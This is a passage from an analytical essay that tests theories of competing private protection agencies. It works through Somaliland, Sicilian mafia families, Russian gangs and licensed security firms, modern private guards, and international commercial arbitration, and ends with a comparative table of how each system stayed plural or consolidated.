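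Somaliland is the closest of these cases to Nozick's third outcome, in which evenly matched agencies accept a common judge instead of continuing to fight. The clans kept their elders and customary law but gave up much of their separate power to make war. Rothbard's reply to Nozick, that linked agencies need not become a state, fails here because the clans deliberately built one. Agreement may have been easier than in the south because one clan family, the Isaaq, made up most of the population, the port of Berbera provided revenue, and foreign powers interfered less. No member of the United Nations recognized Somaliland until Israel did in December 2025.

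The settlement held less well in the east, where many people of the Dhulbahante clan had never wanted to separate from Somalia. In 2023 their militias fought Somaliland's army for months and drove it away from the town of Las Anod. That October the federal government in Mogadishu recognised the administration the Dhulbahante had set up.

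## Protection sold by armed groups: Sicily and post-Soviet Russia

In Sicily from the nineteenth century, and in Russia from the late 1980s, armed groups sold protection because the police and courts protected property badly. Unlike the Somali militias that guarded ports and convoys for a fee, they worked in countries that had a government. They served paying clients, as Friedman's agencies would, and they could also use force against their rivals and the clients themselves. The judges at the Champagne fairs had no such power over one another, so these markets are a closer test of how rival protectors behave.

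### The mafia as a business

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta treats the mafia as an industry that sells protection. Volkov's *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak* (1998) summarises Gambetta's explanation of how it began. Sicilians did not trust one another enough to trade safely, so they wanted guarantors. Former guards of the feudal estates and soldiers home from war, who knew how to use violence, supplied the service. The anthropologist Anton Blok had earlier put more weight on the new Italian state, which claimed authority over western Sicily but could not enforce its laws there. The two explanations are compatible, since people most need a private guarantor where the courts do not work.

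Gambetta argued that many customers paid willingly. In *Organizing Crime*, the economists Leeson and Rogers quote Antonio Calderone, a mafioso from Catania, who said that almost every Sicilian business of a certain size turned to the mafia, both to work in peace and to keep firms from northern Italy out of its markets. Excluding competitors has little to do with defending anyone's rights, and it harmed everyone who would have bought from the northern firms.

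Each mafia firm, or family, controls a territory. Leeson and Rogers put the number of families at somewhat over a hundred, most with 10 to 30 members. The largest, the Calderone family in Catania, had 214 people at its height, only 44 of them full members. A boss directs his soldiers through captains, and nobody may sell protection in his area without his permission. A businessman with a project in another family's territory has to ask permission through his own protector. When a construction firm linked to Calderone's family opened a site in Messina and local men demanded money, one of them was soon dead.

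Territories suit the protection business for two reasons. Near home, a protector can most easily watch his clients and anyone who threatens them. A family that controls a street alone also has an interest in leaving the shops solvent, like Olson's stationary bandit. The shopkeeper may therefore pay less than he would to several gangs, but he has no rival protector to turn to.

The families also tried to govern relations among themselves. Three neighbouring families formed a district, and the district bosses sat on a provincial commission. Its rules required anyone planning a killing to get permission from the boss of the territory where it would happen.

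| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Commissions formed in all but two provinces |
| 1963 | A war between families dissolved them |
| 1969 | The commissions revived after the war |
| 1975 | A national commission formed |
| 1978–81 | A second war dissolved the system, which then revived |
| Mid-1980s to 2006 | One faction, the Corleonesi, ran the commission |

The families never merged into one firm, but they did not compete stably either. The commission was a way both to settle disputes and to keep out newcomers, two functions that Cowen and Caplan argued about. It broke down when important families quarrelled, and after the second mafia war the victorious faction dominated it. The number of families is therefore a poor measure of how many independent powers there were.

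### Cheap entry and powerful bosses

Leeson and Rogers ask why the mafia has bosses when some criminal groups do without them. They start from the premise that it is easy to become a protector. One man with a gun can guard a shop, and his customers live nearby and pay in cash. If anyone can enter the trade, fees will fall, so existing protectors gain a great deal by colluding to limit their numbers.

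Collusion needs a punishment for cheats, and criminals can use violence. In the invented cartel discussed earlier, each agency earns 20 a year and stays loyal only if δ, the weight it gives to next year's money, is at least 0.8. If the others also wreck a cheat's premises the following year, costing him 100, the threshold falls to about 0.35, so even quite impatient members will keep to the agreement.

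But letting every member use violence is dangerous. A mistaken killing can't be refunded like a fine, and it may start a war that destroys the whole cartel. Leeson and Rogers argue that members therefore give up their power to punish to one boss. Bosses also make agreements between territories simpler. If two areas have a hundred protectors each, two hundred people have to agree, but only two do if each area has a boss. However, a boss may use his power against his own men.

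In their theory, low start-up costs lead to hierarchy. The comparison case is Caribbean piracy in the early eighteenth century, where start-up costs were high. A pirate needed a ship with cannon, experienced sailors and some knowledge of where merchant ships would be. At the peak there were about 2,400 pirates in crews averaging 80 men, so only about 30 crews competed. Pirates set no limits on entry and did not divide up the sea. Crews elected their captains and could vote them out, and captains had special authority only in battle. Pirates could have colluded, since most lived on the same island, New Providence in the Bahamas, between voyages.

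The contrast is suggestive, but piracy and selling protection differ in more than their start-up costs. Pirates robbed ships across several seas and seldom met the same victim twice, so one crew's theft barely reduced another's income. That alone would give pirate crews less reason to collude than two mafia families collecting from the same street.

Leeson and Rogers also cite the mafia's move into heroin in the 1970s. The trade needed chemists, laboratories and foreign suppliers, and members worked with whomever they liked, mostly ignoring family boundaries. This is better evidence, because it compares the same people in two businesses. However, the national commission formed after the move into heroin had begun, and the Corleonesi took control later still, which complicates the comparison. Leeson and Rogers reply that the commission regulated protection, not drugs. They also accept that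 police pressure may partly explain why the Palermo commission stopped holding full meetings in the 1990s.

Thompson (2024) instead explains the hierarchy of the American Cosa Nostra as mainly a way to keep the peace among its members. The group needed this partly because a member who settled a quarrel with a murder brought police attention on everyone but bore only part of the consequences, so he was too ready to kill. Bosses and an internal court system gave the group a way to limit such disputes.

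Leeson and Rogers's theory challenges Friedman's expectation that there would be too many agencies to conspire. If they are right, the easy entry that allows many agencies to exist also gives established agencies the strongest incentive to close the market, and those agencies have the weapons to do it.

### Russia's enforcement partners

Private business became legal in the Soviet Union in the second half of the 1980s, and gangs began collecting money from street traders almost at once. Police recorded 1,122 cases of extortion in 1986, 4,621 in 1989 and a peak of 17,169 in 1996, according to Volkov's *Силовое предпринимательство в современной России* ("Violent Entrepreneurship in Contemporary Russia", 2002). Experts thought only about one victim in four went to the police. Many of the gangsters were wrestlers, boxers and weightlifters whose state-funded clubs were running out of money, and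 others had fought in Afghanistan.

Some Russian businessmen paid gangs out of fear, but many also found them useful. The courts were slow and could not enforce their decisions, the police had little sympathy for private traders, and traders who got their first capital from the black market did not want officials looking into it. Volkov calls the service that developed "enforcement partnership". Russians called the protector a *krysha*, or roof.

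A large deal between, say, an importer and a wholesaler would go roughly as follows:

1. Each firm asked the other whom it "worked with", meaning who protected it.
2. The two protectors met, and each checked that the other really belonged to the group he named and how strong that group was.
3. They guaranteed the deal on behalf of their clients.
4. The firms signed an ordinary contract.
5. If one firm failed to pay, the protectors met again to agree on compensation. If they could not agree, they might fight.

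Volkov notes that fighting was often more expensive than negotiating, especially if a long war damaged the businesses that gave both sides their income. Friedman predicted that protectors would negotiate for this reason, and that they would make arrangements before any dispute arose. But these protectors bargained directly, without a neutral judge, so a client's chance of recovering his money depended on his protector's strength as well as on the merits of his claim.

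Protection took the least effort to provide when people already feared the gang's name. Gang leaders let smaller crews use their names in return for a share of the takings, much as a restaurant chain sells franchises. One young man in St Petersburg was paid $500 for killing an airport manager and was allowed to say he belonged to the Murmansk group, which was probably worth more to him than the money. The gang leader Alexander Malyshev could collect a share from crews he did not supervise, and a leader could keep collecting from abroad or from prison.

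Volkov writes that other gangs would destroy a crew without permission to use an established name, or help the police imprison its members. Cowen and Sutter's Young Guns faced much the same treatment, except that an established Russian gang might sell a new crew a place.

Gangs charged firms more as they became more involved in the business. At first a gang collected cash for keeping other gangs away. Later it might put its own bookkeeper into the firm and take a fixed share of the profits, usually 20 to 30 per cent. Finally it might invest in the firm, put someone on the board and claim up to half the profits. A gang that recovered a debt kept about half the money. Volkov believes that using a gang was often cheaper than doing business legally, given high taxes and useless courts, but he acknowledges that nobody had measured this.

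### Licensed security firms

In March 1992 a Russian law allowed private companies to sell protection. By the end of 1997 the country had about 10,200 licensed security and detective agencies with 140,600 employees, an average of 14 each. Volkov counts fewer than 20 large ones. Police counted 952 organised criminal groups in 1991 and 6,743 in 1996, though part of the increase may reflect closer police attention.

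Russia had the ten thousand agencies that Friedman's defenders considered too many to conspire, and they do not seem to have formed a national cartel. But the large firms were not fully independent of one another. Most of their senior staff came from the KGB, the interior ministry or military intelligence and kept up their old connections. In St Petersburg, one major firm was widely seen as belonging to the interior ministry and three others to the KGB's successor. Volkov describes the big companies as privatised segments of the state's security services.

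Security firms competed with the gangs for the same clients. According to Barsukova's *The Government and Bandits* (2012), gangs took 10 to 30 per cent of a client's profit, while the firms charged fixed prices under a contract. The firms were licensed, paid taxes and could get into official databases. They charged 15 to 40 per cent to collect a debt, so a client owed $100,000 would keep at least $60,000, compared with about $50,000 if a gang collected it.

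The competition was sometimes violent. When the Moscow firm Alex took on a client in St Petersburg, a local gang telephoned threats, called a meeting and threw a grenade into the firm's office, but Alex kept the client. Some gangs instead got licences themselves. A leader of the Tambov group, one of the strongest gangs in St Petersburg, ran a security company called Scorpion, which hired police officers to do part of its work until the authorities closed it in 1996.

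### From protection to ownership

A figure from 1994, which the interior ministry more or less repeated in 1997, put the number of Russian businesses controlled by criminal groups at 40,000. Volkov points out in *Бандиты и капиталисты* ("Bandits and Capitalists") that this was four times the number of medium and large enterprises the government had privatised by then, so most of the businesses must have been small. The figure also did not distinguish firms that paid a monthly fee from firms that a gang owned. In a 1996–97 survey, 53 per cent of entrepreneurs said they regularly paid for protection, but some of that money went to legal companies.

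Volkov closely followed one gang led by a former wrestler he calls Valery, who started in the late 1980s with about thirty men. They bought vodka from shop managers and resold it at twice the price after seven in the evening, when official sales stopped. They went on to protect a market, shops and cafés, then bought a farm near Pskov and opened a meat-processing plant. Valery also ran a motel for a member of the Tambov group who was in prison, in return for half the income. He threw out the pickpockets, and when a senior criminal objected, he explained that tourists who had been robbed would not spend money in the bar.

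A protector who shares in the profits has reason to look after the business, as Valery did, and more to lose in a war. By 1998 the Tambov group held the largest share of a company that dominated petrol sales in north-western Russia. Ownership made gangs more peaceful, but a client could not easily dismiss a protector who owned half his company, and the protector could become his boss.

Some of the gangs consolidated. Malyshev brought many smaller crews under his name in 1991, and Barsukova writes that competition in the early 1990s produced larger, richer and more disciplined groups. But the number of groups that police counted kept rising until at least 1996, and Valery's gang, which seems to have started under Malyshev, became independent. Rivalry had not reduced the market to one or two private powers before the state began to recover.

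### Who drove out the gangs?

Volkov, in *Скрытая фрагментация российского государства* ("The Hidden Fragmentation of the Russian State"), dates the peak of criminal protection to 1991–96. He cites an expert estimate that by 1998 only 10 per cent of St Petersburg's "roofs" were wholly criminal. Most of the decline therefore came before Vladimir Putin, who promised to restore the state's monopoly of force, became president in 2000. Barsukova likewise concludes that competition from licensed firms, not police repression, began to push the gangs out. Many gangsters also left the trade to become businessmen, and others died in shootings.

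So far competition had worked, since clients moved to a cheaper and less frightening supplier. But the estimate leaves out mixed arrangements, in which criminals, security firms and officials worked together. Serving officials also sold protection on their own account, and no private firm could match their power to send tax inspectors, fire inspectors or an armed police unit to a client's competitor and claim they were only doing their job.

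These officials sometimes fought one another. On 2 December 1994 men from President Boris Yeltsin's security service followed the banker Vladimir Gusinsky to his Moscow office, beat his guards and made them lie in the snow for two hours. Gusinsky's company had a private security force of up to 1,500 men, led by a former deputy head of the KGB. He called the police, who checked the attackers' papers and left. He then called a friend who ran the Moscow branch of the state security service, and who sent men. They arrived firing into the air. The shooting stopped when one of them recognised a former colleague on the other side. Gusinsky went abroad, and his friend lost his job. Volkov treats the affair as a fight between two protection firms, won by the one with an office in the Kremlin.

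In the 2000s the government improved commercial law and the courts, which reduced the need for private guarantors. It also prosecuted gang leaders, some of them very late. Odynova (2012), in *Tambov Gang Boss Jailed for 15 Years*, reported that a Moscow court had convicted the Tambov leader of extortion. Prosecutors said he had collected monthly payments from a St Petersburg shopping centre as recently as 2005 and 2006. Barsukova argues that individual officials benefited most, by selling the state's power to private clients. The trade continued, and Yapparova (2019), in *Above the law*, found that police and Federal Security Service officers were among those selling violence for hire.

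Rivalry among private sellers lowered prices and displaced many gangs. The people who finally concentrated power controlled institutions that the Soviet state had built, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether private agencies would have merged if left alone. Federico Varese, a sociologist who compared Russia with Sicily in 1994, thought a Sicilian-style order was likely because both places combined a demand for protection with a supply of trained men. Volkov's expectation that Russia's gangs would change faster proved more accurate. He reasoned that they lacked the stable clan structure he saw in Sicily and had formed after the collapse of a strong state.

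### Does illegality explain the violence?

A defender of Friedman could reply that neither market was free. Customers of an illegal firm cannot safely sue it, compare its prices openly or complain to a newspaper, and no court will uphold an arbitration contract between rival firms. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, counts prohibition among the sources of organised crime, alongside distance from the state and the collapse of its institutions. In Thompson's account of the American mafia, bosses exist partly to limit police attention.

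The Russian case partly supports this reply. Once the law let security companies operate openly, they offered fixed prices and contracts and took business from the gangs within a few years. But they were selling state connections as well as better service, and they were supervised by a ministry that could withdraw their licences. Their good behaviour may owe as much to state supervision as to competition.

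Illegality may also have kept these markets more divided. A Sicilian family that openly conquered the island would have drawn a response from the Italian army, and Valery's arrest in 1992 interrupted his gang's growth. If so, removing the state would remove a limit on consolidation as well as a cause of violence.

Leeson and Rogers observe that a cartel of hitmen risks little extra punishment by killing a member who cheats, because its members already face long prison terms, while a cartel of vitamin makers would risk much more. Friedman's defenders expect legal protective agencies to behave like the vitamin makers. Today, though, vitamin makers refrain from killing partly because a state would jail them for murder. Without a state, other agencies would have to punish the killers, and those agencies might belong to the same cartel.

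## Private security and commercial arbitration today

Most private enforcers today are licensed companies that advertise, sign contracts and pay taxes, as Russia's security firms began to do in the 1990s. Private arbitrators settle commercial disputes between companies in different countries. Supporters of protective agencies see both industries as proof that competing providers can coexist peacefully, but critics answer that they do so only because a state backs them. The two industries test different parts of the supporters' theory, since guards watch property and sometimes use force, while arbitrators only decide who is right.

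### Guards and police

In 2011 the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated that the world had about 20 million private guards, twice the number of police. According to Reuters' *World has more private security guards than police* (2011), the industry had grown by 200 to 300 per cent in two or three decades.

Private guards outnumber police in more than 40 countries, about a fifth of the world's total, according to a 2017 comparison by the *Guardian* newspaper reported in Security Today's *Private Security Outnumber Police Around the World* (2017). The same article also says that guards outnumber police in at least half of the world's countries, but the lower figure is safer. The country estimates below come mainly from *The Guardian* (2017), a summary of the same research in the Canadian police magazine Blue Line.

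| Place | Private guards | Police | Guards per police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (2011) | 20 million | 10 million | 2.0 |
| India (2017) | 7 million | 1.4 million | 5.0 |
| China (2017) | 5 million | 2.7 million | 1.9 |
| United States (2017) | 1.1 million | about 660,000 | 1.7 |

The American guard figure comes from the Department of Labor, but the Indian and Chinese ones are estimates. The Pulitzer Center reports that almost half a million active guards in South Africa were thought to outnumber the police and army combined in 2015. All these counts combine unarmed guards at office reception desks with armed patrolmen.

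Figures on concentration are patchier. *An assessment of households' perceptions of private security companies and crime*, a study of urban Ghana, lists about 2,000 security firms in Kenya in 2005, the largest of which had 10,000 staff at 68 locations. The American company Allied Universal bought its British rival G4S in 2021, giving it about 800,000 employees, or some 4 per cent of the world's guards if the 2011 total still held. The industry therefore has both thousands of small firms and a few giants that grow by buying other firms. Friedman's view that size brings little advantage in ordinary protective work explains the small firms better than the giants.

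### When two firms' clients clash

An American security guard generally has the powers of any citizen and of the property owner who hires him. He can tell a trespasser to leave and use reasonable force if the trespasser refuses. He can usually hold a suspected shoplifter for a short time, and he can sometimes make a citizen's arrest. He cannot get a search warrant or jail anyone.

Private guards are in some ways freer than police, because the constitutional limits on searches and questioning mostly bind government officers. EBSCO's *Private police and guards* lists this freedom among the advantages of hiring privately. Sklansky's *The Private Police* (1999) examines what private policing could teach lawyers about criminal procedure and constitutional law. The main restraints on guards are the ordinary laws on assault, false imprisonment and trespass, and in many places the risk that they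 or their employers will lose a licence.

Suppose a nightclub and a warehouse both claim the alley between them, and each has hired a different security firm. The nightclub's guard tells a lorry driver to move, and the warehouse's guard tells him to stay. Each guard may remove trespassers from his client's land, but the dispute is about whose land it is. If a guard guesses wrong and uses force, he has committed an assault, and his firm may have to pay damages. The sensible course is to call the police, who will keep the peace without deciding who owns the alley. The owners can then negotiate or go to court, whereas Russian protectors would have met to compare their strength.

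In the earlier invented dispute, a much stronger agency expected to gain 80 from fighting and 45 from a fair arbitrator. If fighting also brings a 40 per cent chance of losing its licence and paying damages, at a combined cost of 100, its expected gain from fighting falls to 40, and the fair hearing becomes the better choice. The police can deter the firm without coming every time, as long as it thinks they might.

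The Small Arms Survey (2011) found that many countries have no official standards for how private security companies store their weapons or train their staff. The industry has largely written its own firearms rules, which only the largest companies are able and willing to apply. Companies keep these rules confidential, so the rules have not spread and differ from firm to firm. Competition here has not led firms towards the common code that some advocates of polycentric law would hope for.

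### San Francisco's privately paid police

The economist Edward Stringham studied San Francisco's Patrol Special Police, an unusual case of private officers doing something close to ordinary police work. They are armed, wear badges and walk beats for the merchants and residents who pay them. In 1916 the city had 1,199 private police and 985 public ones, according to Reason's *San Francisco's Private Police Force*. The city's Police Commission appoints the Patrol Specials, and under the city charter an officer owns his beat and may sell it to a buyer the commission approves. An Icelandic chieftain could also sell his chieftaincy, but he didn't need anyone's approval.

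In *Private Policing in San Francisco*, Stringham surveyed clients of the Patrol Specials to find out why they paid for protection when they could rely on the city police. He concluded that the Patrol Specials provided safety the city police did not. The survey covered people who had already chosen to buy the service, so it is better evidence that customers were satisfied than that the patrols reduced crime.

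*The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement* (Heaton, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) found no short-term change in crime after a university's private police force expanded its patrol area. It also compared places on either side of the patrol boundary to detect longer-term effects. For the University of Chicago's force, this method has shown 55 per cent more crime just outside the boundary than just inside it. Some offenders may have moved a few streets away, in which case the patrols partly shifted crime to neighbouring areas.

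Mission Local's *Patrol Specials Under Scrutiny* (2010) counted 13 Patrol Specials, down from roughly six dozen in 1994, when the Police Commission was about to take away their power of arrest. Loss of customers did not cause this decline. A study managed for the commission by the San Francisco Controller's Office (2010) recommended that the city end its relationship with the Patrol Specials. Stringham found evidence that city police officers were using regulations to restrict competition and take over the private officers' business.

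The police had something to gain because private clients can also hire public police, including officers who are off duty or working overtime, as the Office of Justice Programs' *New Perspectives in Policing* explains. San Francisco's city force therefore competed with the Patrol Specials while being part of the government that regulated them. But a city has good reason to worry about armed men with badges whom it does not fully control. Cowen and Sutter worried about newcomers, but here the dominant agency squeezed out an older one, using legal powers that no private firm had.

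### One award, from contract to enforcement

Leeson (2008), in *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?*, gives the example of a Bulgarian importer who orders grade A leather from an Argentine exporter and receives what he considers grade B. Their dispute might go through the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris, which runs the best-known arbitration service, as follows:

1. The original contract contains a clause sending disputes to ICC arbitration. It may also name the place of arbitration, the governing law and the number of arbitrators.
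2. The Bulgarian files a request with the ICC, and the Argentine replies.
3. On a panel of three, each side usually nominates one arbitrator, and the third presides. For smaller claims the ICC normally uses a single arbitrator, who should decide within six months.
4. The tribunal hears the evidence and orders the exporter to pay. The ICC's own court, a supervisory body that does not hear cases, approves the award before the tribunal issues it.
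5. The exporter pays, bargains for a discount or refuses.
6. If he refuses, the Bulgarian takes the award to a court in Argentina, or in another country where the exporter has assets.
7. Once that court recognises the award, its officers can seize the exporter's property as they would for a local debt.

The first five steps are private. The last two depend on the New York Convention, a United Nations treaty of 1958 whose members agree to enforce arbitral awards made in other countries. Leeson counted 134 members by 2003, and there are now more than 170. A judge can refuse enforcement for a few reasons, such as a party's lack of notice, a tribunal that exceeded its authority or a conflict with public policy. He cannot rehear the argument about the leather. If the exporter kept money in the United States, the Bulgarian could petition the federal court where the money was, generally within three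 years of the award, according to MoloLamken's *How do I enforce my international arbitration award in the U.S.?*

Under the convention, a court will enforce an award from a new arbitration institution on the same terms as one from the ICC. The established institutions do not control access to enforcement, so they cannot shut out a newcomer the way Cowen and Sutter's club shuts out Young Guns.

Companies can choose among hundreds of arbitration bodies, and the largest are growing. The ICC received an average of about 57 cases a year between 1923 and 1976 and 318 a year between 1976 and 1998. In 2025 it received 881 cases under its arbitration rules, involving 2,531 parties from 147 countries and territories (ICC, 2026). It had a record 1,869 cases pending at the end of the year, worth about $299 billion. The average pending case was worth $172 million but the median only $14 million, because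 a few very large disputes raise the average. ICC's *2025 DRS Statistics* (2026) lists 607 awards approved that year, 444 of them final. By comparison, the arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce handled 204 new cases in 2024, according to Jus Mundi's *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026).

### How often do losers pay?

Lawyers often say that losers comply with about 90 per cent of arbitration awards without a court's help. Leeson traced one version of the figure to an ICC estimate. Another came from a survey of 129 large corporations by Queen Mary University of London (2008) and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. In the university's summary of the results, 84 per cent of the corporate lawyers said the losing side complied voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their cases. The companies surveyed needed enforcement proceedings in 11 per cent of cases, according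 to Mondaq's *International Arbitration The Preferred Method Of Cross-Border Dispute Resolution, Says Survey* (2008). The survey relied on lawyers' recollections of their own companies' cases.

In *Complying in the Shadow of the Award*, Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues (2025) matched ICC awards from arbitrations based in the United States with court cases about those awards. They calculated that losers had complied voluntarily with at most 74.2 per cent. The true rate may be lower, since a winner who never went to court may have given up rather than been paid. The sample covers only one institution and one country, but it is still much better evidence than the surveys, which relied on recollections.

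Rogers and colleagues also found that many losers pay after the winner has filed a court case but before a judge forces them to. Counting such payments as voluntary makes arbitration look more independent of the state than it is. *Dispute Resolution Provisions that Dissuade Intransigent Debtors and Empower Creditors* (National Law Review, 2023) describes a debtor who owed about $38 million on a judgment and "voluntarily" paid about $30 million after investigators had pursued him to a London restaurant. Collection cost about $10 million, which left $20 million before the creditor paid the firm that had financed the effort.

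As Leeson himself points out, even a true compliance rate of 90 per cent would not show that the state was unimportant. Losers may pay because they know a court would otherwise make them, so high compliance could be a sign that the New York Convention works well.

### Leeson's estimate of what the state adds

To separate the two explanations, Leeson measured whether countries traded more after joining the convention. He used a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for studying trade, which predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. His data covered 157 countries from 1950 to 1999. In simplified form, the model is

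log(trade) = α + β₁(both are members) + β₂(only one is a member) + other influences + error.

The other influences include a shared language or border, colonial history and trade agreements. Leeson also controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. He estimated β₁ at 0.325. Because the model uses logarithms, this means that two members trade about 38 per cent (e^0.325 − 1) more than two similar countries outside the convention. If only one country is a member, the gain is 15 per cent.

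Leeson calls this modest, since he found that a regional trade agreement raised trade by 164 per cent and a shared currency by nearly 200 per cent. He concludes that state enforcement helps trade but is not essential to it, and that much trade must depend on private arrangements. These include ethnic networks and letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once he presents the right documents.

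However, the result is fragile. When Leeson let each country's circumstances change from decade to decade, the effect became negative. He calls it small, but the coefficient of −0.26 means that two members traded about 23 per cent less than two outsiders. He suggests that countries joined because their trade was doing badly, and finds some evidence of this in the years when they joined. If so, even the 38 per cent may be too low. To correct for this, he looked for something that influenced membership but not trade, and found nothing suitable.

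Adding the previous year's trade to the model reduced the effect of joint membership to about 7 per cent, which he considers negligible. But that is only the first year's effect, and in such a model the gains build up as each year's trade raises the next year's. The model also leaves out pairs of countries that did not trade.

A more basic limit is that the world without the convention, in Leeson's comparison, still had states. Before 1958 a trader could sue in a national court, and a 1927 treaty already provided for enforcing some foreign awards. Governments also protected ports and warehouses and jailed thieves throughout the period. His estimate therefore measures what one treaty added, not how much trade would survive if no state enforced anything.

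The treaty's effect is clearer in later research on investment. Myburgh and Paniagua (2016) found that better access to international arbitration increased foreign direct investment, with larger effects for big projects and in countries with weak institutions. Leeson, by contrast, had found slightly larger trade gains among richer countries, whose courts tend to be better. Investors may gain most where they distrust the local courts, since a factory is much harder to move than a shipment of goods.

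### Diamond dealers

The diamond trade comes closer to independence from the state. Dealers pass stones to one another on credit, often on a verbal promise. Diamonds are small, valuable and easy to hide, so a dishonest dealer could leave the country with the stones before a court acted. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) explained how New York's dealers managed without relying on courts.

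Members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, a major diamond exchange, agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators. If a member does not pay an award, the club can suspend or expel him, and exchanges in other countries will hear about it. Bernstein describes a dealer's good name as a kind of bond that he forfeits if he cheats. Many dealers were Orthodox Jews who shared a community, so a cheat also risked his family's standing and his children's prospects in the business.

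Suppose a dealer holds $1 million of other people's stones and expects to earn $150,000 a year from next year on. If his discount factor δ is 0.9, his future income from the trade is worth 150,000 × 0.9/0.1, or $1.35 million, so he does better by returning the stones. If his expected income falls to $100,000 a year, his future income is worth only $900,000, less than the stones. The threat of expulsion then no longer deters him from keeping them, although the club's rules are the same.

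Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes low-wage workers in India displacing better-paid Western diamond merchants, and the mining company De Beers selling directly to consumers. Both changes would make a place in the New York diamond trade less valuable. Consumers also demanded more political oversight of previously secretive networks. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), Richman reported that trust among merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the trade's arbitration.

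Bernstein's evidence shows that people with access to a working legal system sometimes prefer a private one, which undercuts the idea that private adjudication is only a poor substitute for courts. But in modern New York, a court can enforce the diamond club's awards and the police will pursue a thief. The Independent Institute carries a review of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* that therefore goes too far, at least for modern New York, in saying the diamond market has for centuries come close to a world where exchange depends on neither the law nor the threat of it.

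The club's power to exclude also raises Cowen's problem. Under American antitrust law, competitors who agree to share information about a dealer and refuse to trade with him may be committing an illegal boycott. A court would have to decide whether they were punishing a cheat or keeping out a rival. Without a state, newcomers whom the club excluded unfairly would have nobody to appeal to.

### Stable competition, or competition under one state?

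Defenders of private enforcement can point out that these providers have competed for decades without fighting, and that their customers can leave. Leeson's *One More Time With Feeling* rejects the claim that private arbitration always takes place in the "shadow of the state". The diamond trade and the many companies that pay awards without a court case partly support him, as does the fact that the ICC had been handling international cases for 35 years before the New York Convention existed.

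Critics reply that security firms don't attack their competitors because the police would arrest their guards, and that arbitrators have no force to compete with. On this view, both industries have many suppliers, but each country has only one final power. This fits private security better. The firms don't settle their clients' serious disputes by force or through their own courts, so their peaceful competition is little evidence of how they would behave if they did. The evidence on arbitration is more mixed. The surveys don't show whether parties pay willingly or because they fear the courts, and Leeson's trade figures switch between positive and negative depending on the method.

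Some evidence comes from awards against governments, which are hard to enforce because much state property is immune from seizure. Pinsent Masons summarises a study by the World Bank's centre for investment disputes of 151 awards of damages. Losers paid voluntarily or settled in 66 per cent of cases, or 90 per cent excluding awards with enforcement still pending. The 66 per cent is not far below the 74.2 per cent ceiling for ICC awards in the United States, even though courts can coerce companies much more easily than governments. That suggests reputation matters, since a government that defaults may put off other investors. The comparison is rough, because the 66 per cent includes settlements, and *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (2025), on disputes between investors and states, reports a lack of information about compliance. Governments can also hold out for a long time, as Russia has done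 by refusing to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who won more than $50 billion in 2014.

A better test would compare similar commercial awards from the same institution against losers with and without assets within reach of member states' courts. The two groups should pay at similar rates if losers pay mainly to protect their reputations, but at sharply different rates if they pay mainly because courts can enforce the awards, especially among losers who do not expect to trade again. Researchers would need to know who eventually paid and how much, which confidentiality makes difficult.

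McMillan and Woodruff (2000) surveyed businesses in five formerly communist economies and Vietnam, where courts were weak, and found that social networks and gossip substituted for the formal legal system. This supports the view that trade can go on without reliable courts, although these countries still had governments that could punish theft and violence.

A good test for private security would be a place where the police could no longer intervene but rival firms still had paying clients. Researchers could see whether the firms agreed on arbitrators, whether they accepted newcomers, and whether customers could change firms safely. Russia in the 1990s is only a partial test, because its large firms had close ties to the security services.

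## Which systems stayed plural, which consolidated, and why

No industry today has rival armed firms serving paying clients where there are no police, so the best available test is to compare the historical cases.

| Case | Who held force | Could clients leave? | Could new enforcers start? | State behind it | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Chieftains and their followers | Farmers could, labourers could not | Only by buying, sharing or inheriting a chieftaincy | None until Norway intervened | About 930 to 1264 | Three men held every chieftaincy, then Norway took over |
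| Champagne fairs | The count's officials, later the king's | Yes, between courts | Only with the count's grant | Yes | About 1180 to 1300 | The king's seizures and taxes drove merchants away |
| Iowa claim clubs | Club members | Only by giving up the farm | One club per township | Distant, but on its way | A few years each | Federal land title arrived |
| California mining camps | The whole camp | Yes, by moving on | Yes, by splitting a district | Distant, then state courts | Two or three years alone | State courts enforced camp rules |
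| Wyoming cattlemen | The association's detectives and hired gunmen | Small owners had no safe alternative | Rivals met an armed invasion | Legislature backed one side | From about 1868 | Cavalry stopped the war of 1892 |
| Anglo-Scottish border | Families and two crowns | Rarely | By birth or royal appointment | Two weak ones | 1249 to 1603 | One king inherited both countries |
| Southern Somalia | Clans, warlords, courts, al-Shabaab | In principle, less and less in practice | Easy for armed men | None, then one that relied on foreign troops | Since 1991 | Still several rivals |
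| Somaliland | Clan militias | In principle | Clans raised their own militias | None | 1991 to 1996 | Clans formed a government |
| Sicily | Mafia families | No local rival to go to | Only with the boss's permission | Yes, but weak and hostile | Since the nineteenth century | Continues |
| Russia | Gangs, security firms, officials | Often, unless a gang owned the business | By licence, or under a gang's name | Weak, then stronger | Late 1980s to 2000s | Licensed firms and officials displaced gangs |
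| Private security | Guards, with police above them | Yes | With a licence in many places | Yes | Decades | Continues |
| Commercial arbitration | Courts only | Yes, in the next contract | Yes | Yes | ICC since 1923 | Continues |

Today, customers can choose freely and safely among rival providers only in private security and commercial arbitration, both of which are backed by a state. In medieval Iceland, which had no state, farmers had a similar freedom for centuries, but other people did not.

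### One winner or many territories?

Nozick's prediction that one agency would defeat the rest has partial support. In Iceland, fewer men came to hold power, and in southern Somalia the Islamic courts and later al-Shabaab came close to winning. But no private enforcer in the table beat all its rivals and then ruled undisturbed. Norway took over Iceland while three men still held chieftaincies, and foreign troops stopped both Somali groups.

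Nozick's mechanism, in which clients leave the losing enforcer, is clearest in Mogadishu, where businessmen moved their money from the warlords to the courts. Iceland's great families grew mostly in other ways.

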